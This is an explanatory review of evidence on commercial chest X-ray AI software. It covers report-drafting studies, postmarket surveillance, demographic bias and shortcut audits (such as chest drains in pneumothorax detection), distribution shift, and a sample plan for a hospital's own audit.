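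Silva Afonso and colleagues didn't test whether the software improves emergency doctors' diagnostic ability, though they conclude that it does so significantly. The doctors and the software read the X-rays separately, so nobody knows how many of the eight nodules a doctor would have accepted among 22 false flags. A trial that randomized patients in this department and let the treating doctor see the boxes would be more informative than one in a hospital where a radiologist reads everything within hours.

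### Report drafting

Software that drafts reports needs separate evidence from software that marks findings on the image. A radiologist can dismiss a box around a false finding in a few seconds, but may miss a false sentence in a report that otherwise reads well. If the draft omits a finding, the radiologist can only catch the omission by reading the image as carefully as they would without a draft, which takes up the time the draft was meant to save.

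Early tests assessed whether the drafts were good enough. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (2023), Huang, Neill and colleagues had emergency physicians rate reports on 500 stored X-rays. The physicians rated the AI's reports about as accurate as those of the hospital's radiologists. In a larger comparison from 2026, also on stored images, seven chest radiologists found 88.4% of AI reports and 89.2% of radiologists' reports acceptable, according to ReachMD. The AI did less well under a stricter standard. Both studies evaluated finished text, so neither could show what a busy radiologist would do with a draft.

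A hospital in Singapore gave its radiologists a simpler drafting tool. The tool listed the findings of Lunit's software, the radiologist accepted or rejected each one, and the tool wrote the accepted ones into a structured report. The software also sorted the reading list by urgency. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) reports that the median time to write a report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and that the average time from the start of a reading session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82.

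These reductions are probably much larger than the AI's real effect. Eight radiologists first reported 1,054 X-rays without AI, then reported the same X-rays with it after a four-week break. None of them used AI first, so some of the gain may come from practice or memory. The first session was live hospital work, while the second used a saved set of images. Two different computer systems also recorded the times, and the first seems to have rounded them to whole minutes.

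The sorted list can't explain the result either, because sorting speeds up urgent X-rays by making others wait, and the average time for normal X-rays fell by 89%. The tool may well save time on normal X-rays, since a radiologist with nothing to add can finish in a few clicks. Radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings in 47% of reports and added one in 3%. They were evidently checking for false findings, but the study didn't measure whether they became worse at noticing what the software had missed.

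### Adverse events, recalls and planned checks

Once a product is on sale, the FDA collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE, and lists recalls separately. It is unclear how many reports or recalls, if any, concern ChestView US or Chest XRay. A search would have to cover both product names and both companies, and finding few entries would not mean that the software had done little harm.

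Somebody has to notice the harm. Suppose the software doesn't mark a small tumour, the doctor also misses it, and another hospital finds the cancer 14 months later. If anyone goes back to the first X-ray, they will probably treat the error as the doctor's, since the doctor was responsible for the reading. The record may not show that the software was running.

The software in this example hasn't malfunctioned either. Gleamer's own test of ChestView US implies that it misses about 17% of nodules, so a miss is part of its expected performance. Unnecessary CT scans are even less likely to lead to a report, because a scan that finds nothing rarely counts as a serious injury. MAUDE also doesn't record how many X-rays the software has read, so nobody can calculate a rate from its reports.

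Recalls have a similar weakness. A recall can be a software update that corrects a fault, and a company that looks hard for faults may issue more recalls than a careless one.

Planned checks of ordinary cases are more reliable. In a 2024 check, two chest radiologists reviewed 2,096 X-rays from seven hospitals in India, South Korea and Thailand that used Lunit's software. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI performs well in postmarketing surveillance study* says reports written with the software were more accurate than the software alone. This supports keeping a doctor involved, but the study didn't include reports written without the software, so it can't show that the software helped.

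Such checks have to be large, because serious misses are rare. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British test of ChestLink, a program designed to report normal X-rays without a doctor. Clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 cases that the program classed as normal. Fifteen of these were clinically significant, or about one for every 650 X-rays the program would have cleared. A hospital that checked 200 such X-rays would most likely have found no clinically significant misses.

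### From a nodule mark to a patient's health

In Alicante, ChestView flagged nodules in 30 of the 346 patients, correctly in 8 and falsely in 22. If the doctors had ordered a CT for all 30, 22 patients would have been scanned because of a false mark.

Most real nodules are not cancer. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested an older program on X-rays from a US lung screening trial. Only 3% of the people the program flagged had lung cancer. At that rate, about one of the 30 Alicante patients would have cancer. Some of the others would need repeat scans for months to check that their nodules weren't growing, and a few might have a biopsy, which can cause a collapsed lung.

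The one patient with cancer benefits only if the doctor would otherwise have missed it and earlier treatment changes the outcome. The gain could be large, since the University of Glasgow puts five-year survival at 55% for stage 1 lung cancer and under 5% for stage 4. But these figures exaggerate the benefit of early detection because survival is counted from diagnosis. If a patient would die in 2030 regardless of treatment, a diagnosis in 2026 instead of 2028 raises recorded survival from two years to four without extending the patient's life.

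The studies follow patients for different distances along this path:

| Study | What it compared | Last step it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Silva Afonso and colleagues, Alicante | Software and doctors, reading separately | True or false mark |
| Hwang, Goo and colleagues, emergency trial | Readings with and without software | Doctor's reading |
| AuntMinnieEurope, Spanish regional hospital | Before and after AI | Referral or CT |
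| Nam and colleagues, checkup trial | Readings with and without software | Cancer diagnosis |
| Woznitza and colleagues, LungIMPACT | Days with and without alerts | Stage and start of treatment |

A trial that measured deaths would have to be very large. Suppose the software reduced the share of lung cancer patients who die within five years from 80% to 75%. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need about 1,100 cancer patients in each group. At LungIMPACT's cancer rate, this would take about 370,000 X-rays, four times as many as in LungIMPACT. In England, family doctors alone request about 2.2 million chest X-rays a year, so there are enough for such a trial. But the assumed benefit is generous, because the software would have to save about half as many patients as there were with cancers it flagged but normal reports.

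## Audits for bias, shortcuts and changing conditions

Gleamer's published accuracy figures for ChestView US are averages over all the adults in its test. A high average can hide worse results in some groups of patients. High accuracy can also depend on image cues unrelated to the disease, and it may not hold at another hospital, on a new machine or a few years later.

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, calculate how poorly software could perform for one group despite a high average. The published sensitivities of Lunit's chest X-ray software average 84%, and women make up about 47% of the patients. If all the misses were in women, the software would find only 66% of the women's abnormalities (1 − 0.16/0.47) and all of the men's. It could miss every abnormality in a group that makes up 14% of the patients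 and still average 86%. These are worst cases, not estimates, but few studies report the figures needed to rule them out. Of 545 studies of commercial radiology products, only 77 gave both the number of patients and the results for each group.

### A drain that gives away the diagnosis

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by putting a tube through the chest wall to let the air out. The tube shows up clearly on the next X-ray, while the edge of the collapsed lung may be a faint line. A network trained on a hospital's archive can therefore score well by recognizing the tube. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) calls a misleading link like this between an image feature and a diagnosis a shortcut. This shortcut fails for patients whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed, because they have no tube, and these are the patients who most need the software.

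In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewing a model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a chest drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain, and about 80% had one. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

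Newer models have the same weakness to varying degrees. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on X-rays and their reports. Five did better when the patients with a pneumothorax had drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained new classifiers on top of one of the six and found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. These figures are uncertain because another network supplied some of the drain labels, and three of the five images they checked by eye had a drain the label had missed.

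Software may be able to detect a pneumothorax without using chest tubes as a shortcut. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, built a program that first finds the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. They reported comparable performance with and without tubes. Software that draws boxes may also be less prone to the shortcut, since training can penalize a box around the tube instead of the air. But Gleamer's published sensitivity for the pleural space combines patients with and without tubes, so outsiders can't check whether ChestView US avoids the shortcut.

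### Imperial College London's audit

In the best-known audit of a chest X-ray foundation model, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), researchers at Imperial College London examined a proprietary model trained on more than 800,000 chest radiographs, over 700,000 of them from India. They used 127,118 radiographs from 42,884 Asian, Black and White patients in Stanford's CheXpert collection. They compared the model with DenseNet-121, a conventional network they had trained on the same collection for an earlier study.

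They began with the features, the list of numbers that each network produces for an image. A method called principal component analysis condensed each list into a few combined scores, of which the first three mostly separated sick patients from healthy ones. The researchers then checked whether those scores also differed between men and women, and between each pair of racial groups, in a sample with 1,000 patients of each race. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on

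*D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

Here *F*₁(*x*) and *F*₂(*x*) are the shares of the two groups that score at or below *x*, and *D* is the widest gap between those shares at any value of *x*. If 60% of women and 45% of men scored at or below some value, and no other value gave a wider gap, *D* would be 0.15. Of the 12 comparisons (three scores for each of four pairs of groups), ten showed a significant difference for the foundation model and four for the conventional network.

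Next, the researchers trained small classifiers on the foundation model's features and tested them on 38,240 radiographs, resampling the test images to balance race, age and disease rates. They set each threshold for an overall false-positive rate of 20%, then subtracted each group's false-positive rate from its sensitivity. By this measure, the classifiers performed 6.8% to 7.8% below their average across groups at recognizing X-rays with no finding in women, and 10.7% to 11.6% below it at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients. These gaps were larger than the conventional network's, and the researchers concluded that the foundation model might be unsafe for clinical use.

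The audit was careful, but it doesn't show that pretraining caused the gaps. The foundation model's weights are private, so they stayed frozen, while all of the conventional network's weights had been adjusted to Stanford's images. The foundation model's classifiers also did worse overall, which suggests they were a poor fit for that hospital. The audit covered one model of an older type, and its figures can't be applied to Chest XRay.

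### Missed diagnoses in vision-language models

Later audits have tested models that learn from both images and text. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero on five public collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On 666 Stanford X-rays, it was about as accurate as three radiologists, but its rate of missed diagnoses varied more between demographic groups than theirs did. On a large Boston collection, it wrongly classed sick patients as healthy more often if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40, and even more often if they were Black women.

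The evidence for individual findings is weaker. In the Spanish collection, the miss rates for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The largest gap, for multiple nodules, was 24.1 points, with a stated 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0. But only 102 cases had that finding. If half were women, chance alone could move the gap by more than 10 points either way, so that interval is far too narrow.

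Sourget and colleagues also tested CheXzero, along with five similar models, and found clear gaps by age but smaller ones by sex and race. The two audits may disagree partly because Sourget and colleagues used measures that don't depend on a threshold, such as AUC, while Yang, Liu and colleagues counted errors at a chosen threshold.

Average accuracy can also hide a model's failure on one disease across all patient groups. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked five open models 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, with equal numbers for each sex, age band and finding. The X-rays included 432 with a pneumothorax. MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, 70%, but found only 38% of the pneumothoraces, while Lingshu was 62% accurate overall and found 67% of them. Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision found none,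 and often gave fluent descriptions of healthy lungs. They also found none in a second collection in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax.

Text given to such a model can also introduce bias. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) showed that models pick up different disease rates for different groups from the examples in a prompt. *Hearsay* (2026) reports that some models give a diagnosis even without an image, and that the diagnosis varies with the patient demographics described in the text. These results matter most for software that drafts reports. DeepHealth has published nothing to suggest that users of Chest XRay can type in a description of the patient.

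### One threshold for every group

Suppose a model scores every patient in group B, sick or healthy, 10 points lower than a similar patient in group A. It still ranks the sick above the healthy equally well within each group, so both groups have the same AUC. But with one threshold for everyone, the model will miss more disease in group B and raise fewer false alarms there.

Chest X-ray classifiers commonly seem to have false-positive rates that differ by race, even when their AUC does not differ significantly. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 classifiers, built from nine pretrained networks, at two US hospitals. AUC did not differ significantly by race within either hospital, but the false-positive rate did for 107 of the 117 classifiers at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford. In Boston, the gap between the racial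 groups with the highest and lowest rates was typically 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding.

Among Boston patients under 40, the typical classifier caught 70 of 100 findings in White patients and 50 of 100 in Hispanic or Latino patients. It also produced more false positives in White patients, 28 per 100 compared with 13 per 100 in Hispanic or Latino patients. A hospital that looked only at false positives would think the software worked better for Hispanic or Latino patients, although it missed more of their findings.

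Lotfinia and colleagues sensibly suggest checking the thresholds before retraining a model, but a difference in AUC may still exist. In Boston, the typical gap in AUC was 0.060, and only a gap above about 0.082 would have been significant, even before the researchers corrected for testing many models. Some audits do find differences in ranking. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, a 2026 study of a pneumonia model, used equal numbers of men and women and a single threshold, and found modestly better ranking and specificity for men.

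### Recognizing a group and treating it differently

Many networks can tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists can barely do. In 2022, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reported that body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, so body size doesn't explain this ability. Yang, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CheXzero's features. It identified female patients with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with an AUC of 0.94, and Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

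A result like this shows that the features contain information about the group, but not that the disease detector uses that information or makes more errors for one group. In *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), sex was the easiest characteristic to predict from a model's features and race the hardest, but the gap in performance was smallest for sex and largest for race. Disease rates also varied considerably by race in that study, and its performance measure depends on disease rates, so they may explain part of the gap.

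In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of models and found that those whose features revealed more about a patient's group tended to have larger gaps in missed diagnoses. The correlation was 0.82 for age on X-rays with no finding, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. Some training methods designed to remove group information or give more weight to badly served groups closed a 20-point age gap in missed cases of enlarged heart, with little loss of overall accuracy. This is better evidence than the correlations that group information contributes to the gaps, although some of the methods change more than the group information.

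Lotfinia and colleagues trained 13 classifiers on features from an untrained network with random weights. All 13 had significant racial differences in false positives. Error rates can therefore differ by race even when the underlying network has not learned to recognize race. To find out whether a product treats groups differently, an auditor has to count its errors in each group.

### Gaps that come from the data

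A difference in error rates can also come from how the model is tested. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) made this argument in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, a reply to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, a 2021 study that found more missed disease in underserved groups.

The first concern was that disease rates differ between groups. In the Stanford collection, 7% to 9% of X-rays of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. A model trained on such data may be more likely to classify younger patients as healthy. If the same threshold is used for all ages, it will then wrongly clear a larger share of the younger patients who are sick. This gap has real effects on those patients, but adjusting the threshold may reduce it.

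Label errors are harder to fix. Suppose doctors overlooked an effusion in 20 of 100 Black patients who had one, and the archive lists those 20 as healthy. A model that correctly flags all 100 will appear to make 20 false positives, while a model that repeats the doctors' mistakes will appear to make none. An audit using those labels would score the worse model higher. A larger sample wouldn't help, because someone has to read the images again to correct the labels.

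Differences in how and when patients are X-rayed can also look like demographic bias. Portable X-rays of patients lying in bed are often of poorer quality than those taken standing, and a group with more emergency admissions will have more portable X-rays. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, traced one performance gap between men and women to chest drains. Among Stanford patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. A classifier that treats drains as a sign of pneumothorax will be misled more often by the men's X-rays. When the researchers balanced the test set so that the same share of men and women had drains, the difference in AUC was no longer significant. Rebalancing the training data by sex might not have solved this.

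Pooling patients from different hospitals can also create a racial gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled their test patients, 40 of the 117 classifiers had a significant racial difference in AUC, although none did within either hospital. Repeated images of the same patient can also produce false findings if a test treats every image as independent. When the researchers shuffled race labels among patients, so that any difference was due to chance, such a test still found a significant difference in false positives 52% of the time. Resampling whole patients instead reduced this to 5%, the rate expected by chance.

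### New hospitals, machines and years

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a 2023 review, describes models that predicted pneumonia by recognizing which hospital had taken the X-ray. As a hypothetical example, if 30% of one hospital's X-rays show pneumonia and 2% of another's do, a model that only recognizes the first hospital's markers will do well on the combined images but won't be able to tell which patients at either hospital have pneumonia.

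The patients may differ too. *The Case for Local AI Development*, a 2026 paper on tuberculosis and silicosis in former miners in southern Africa, argues that software developed elsewhere predictably loses accuracy when diseases and imaging methods differ from those in its training data. Such differences may partly explain ChestView's lower sensitivity in Bern and Alicante, though those studies also used different reference standards from Gleamer's.

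A model that works well for every patient group at one hospital may not do so at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues examined 16 pairings of a finding with a patient characteristic. In five of them, the models with the smallest gaps between groups at the original hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Overall accuracy carried over much more reliably.

Conditions also change within a hospital, which may replace an X-ray machine, change its image processing or start using a new kind of implant. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that results broken down by sex or age can't reveal a problem that nobody recorded, and that automatic alarms for unusual images can miss subtle changes in how a machine takes them. None of the audits described here followed a product for several years, so it is unclear how quickly a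 product's accuracy might change.

### One model under many products

A flaw in a foundation model could affect every product built on it. DeepHealth says that Chest XRay and its European counterpart share an underlying model, and it plans to use that model to detect more findings. If the model handles X-rays from one type of portable machine badly, the detectors built on it might all do worse on the same patients. A hospital that bought several of them would not be getting independent checks.

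The Imperial researchers thought a flaw was more likely to persist if developers kept the foundation model frozen. Fine-tuning the whole network might remove the flaw, though it can also teach the network new shortcuts from the product's own training data. DeepHealth hasn't published which method it used.

Kale and Bajwa's results show that a model sometimes inherits a flaw from the model it was built on. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu are both medical versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which found no pneumothoraces. HuatuoGPT-Vision also found none, but Lingshu found 67% of them. A simple classifier could detect pneumothorax from the internal features of even the models that always answered "no", so those features contained some of the relevant information. Lingshu's additional training may have taught it to use that information.

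There is also evidence that broad pretraining helps at new hospitals. The Imperial paper cites two studies in which pretraining on large collections improved results on data from new sources. A plausible reason is that memorizing one hospital's markers helps a model less when its training images come from many hospitals. But the benefit isn't guaranteed. Pedersen and colleagues cite a comparison across four public collections in which no type of network consistently performed well on new data. Yang, Liu and colleagues found that CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups than a conventional network on the Boston test images, but generally larger gaps on the other collections.

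Pretraining may matter less for racial gaps than the Imperial audit suggested. Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained networks on natural data, on racially balanced data and on reports with demographic terms removed, and the gaps in false positives hardly changed. Their classifiers all used frozen features, so the result may not apply to a fully fine-tuned product. The risk of inherited flaws justifies testing each product separately, but it isn't a good reason to prefer an unaudited task-specific model.

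### An audit a hospital could run

A hospital can test for many of these problems on its own stored X-rays before it switches the software on. It should choose the groups to compare before looking at the results, because comparing 20 groups will probably turn up a "significant" difference by chance. Sex, age band and race (where the hospital records it) are obvious choices. Portable and fixed machines should be separate groups, as should pneumothorax patients with and without a drain. Using only one X-ray per patient avoids repeated images.

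The main difficulty is finding enough patients with rare conditions. Rearranging the formula for a 95% confidence interval gives roughly how many patients with the finding a hospital needs to measure an expected sensitivity *p* to within *d* either way:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a sensitivity of 90%, plus or minus 5 percentage points, *n* is 139. Dividing *n* by the share of X-rays with the finding gives the number of X-rays to collect. The shares in the first three rows below come from *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, a 2026 study of 940 patients who also had a CT scan. The last row assumes that half the patients with a pneumothorax have a drain.

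| Finding | Share of X-rays | X-rays needed for one group | X-rays needed for men and women separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 21.0% | 660 | 1,330 |
| Nodule or mass | 9.7% | 1,440 | 2,870 |
| Pneumothorax | 2.2% | 6,220 | 12,440 |
| Pneumothorax without a drain | 1.1% | 12,440 | 24,890 |

The 940 patients in that study included only 21 with a pneumothorax. If software found 18 of the 21, its sensitivity would be 86%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 65% to 95%. Small case counts also limit very large studies. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a 2026 study, covered 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers.

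A hospital can search its records for patients with a pneumothorax until it has about 139 men and 139 women without drains, instead of reading 24,890 X-rays. It can measure false flags on a separate random sample of a few hundred X-rays from each group. Old reports won't list a pneumothorax that everyone missed, so the search should also cover CT scans done within a day or two of the X-ray. A small hospital might need to share the work with others, and each should then report its own results as well as the total.

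At least two radiologists should read the images without seeing the software's boxes, and a third can settle disagreements. They should have access to any CT scan and later imaging.

The hospital should run the software at the settings it plans to use. For a product like ChestView US, that means counting solid boxes alone, then solid and dotted boxes together. It should compare both sensitivity and false flags for each group. If a group has lower sensitivity and fewer false flags, the hospital should first ask the company about the threshold. If it has lower sensitivity but more false flags, the model is probably worse at reading that group's X-rays.

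Auditors also have to choose the measure of fairness in advance, because different measures can lead to different conclusions. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* compared nine models on 814 patients. The winning model was the only one with no detected bias in how well its scores agreed with the radiologists'. The runner-up failed that test but passed two others based on error rates.

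The hospital should keep the test images and run them again after every update, including updates that the FDA has authorized in advance. It should compare the results patient by patient, because a slightly better total can hide new misses. If the old version found 125 of 139 pneumothoraces and the new one finds 126, the new one may have found seven that the old one missed and missed six that the old one found. All six might be in patients without a chest drain.

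Retesting on the same images can't detect a change in the hospital's patients or machines, so the hospital also needs a fresh sample about once a year and whenever it replaces equipment. A radiologist should review the missed findings each time, since a pattern in them may point to a group that the audit didn't list.
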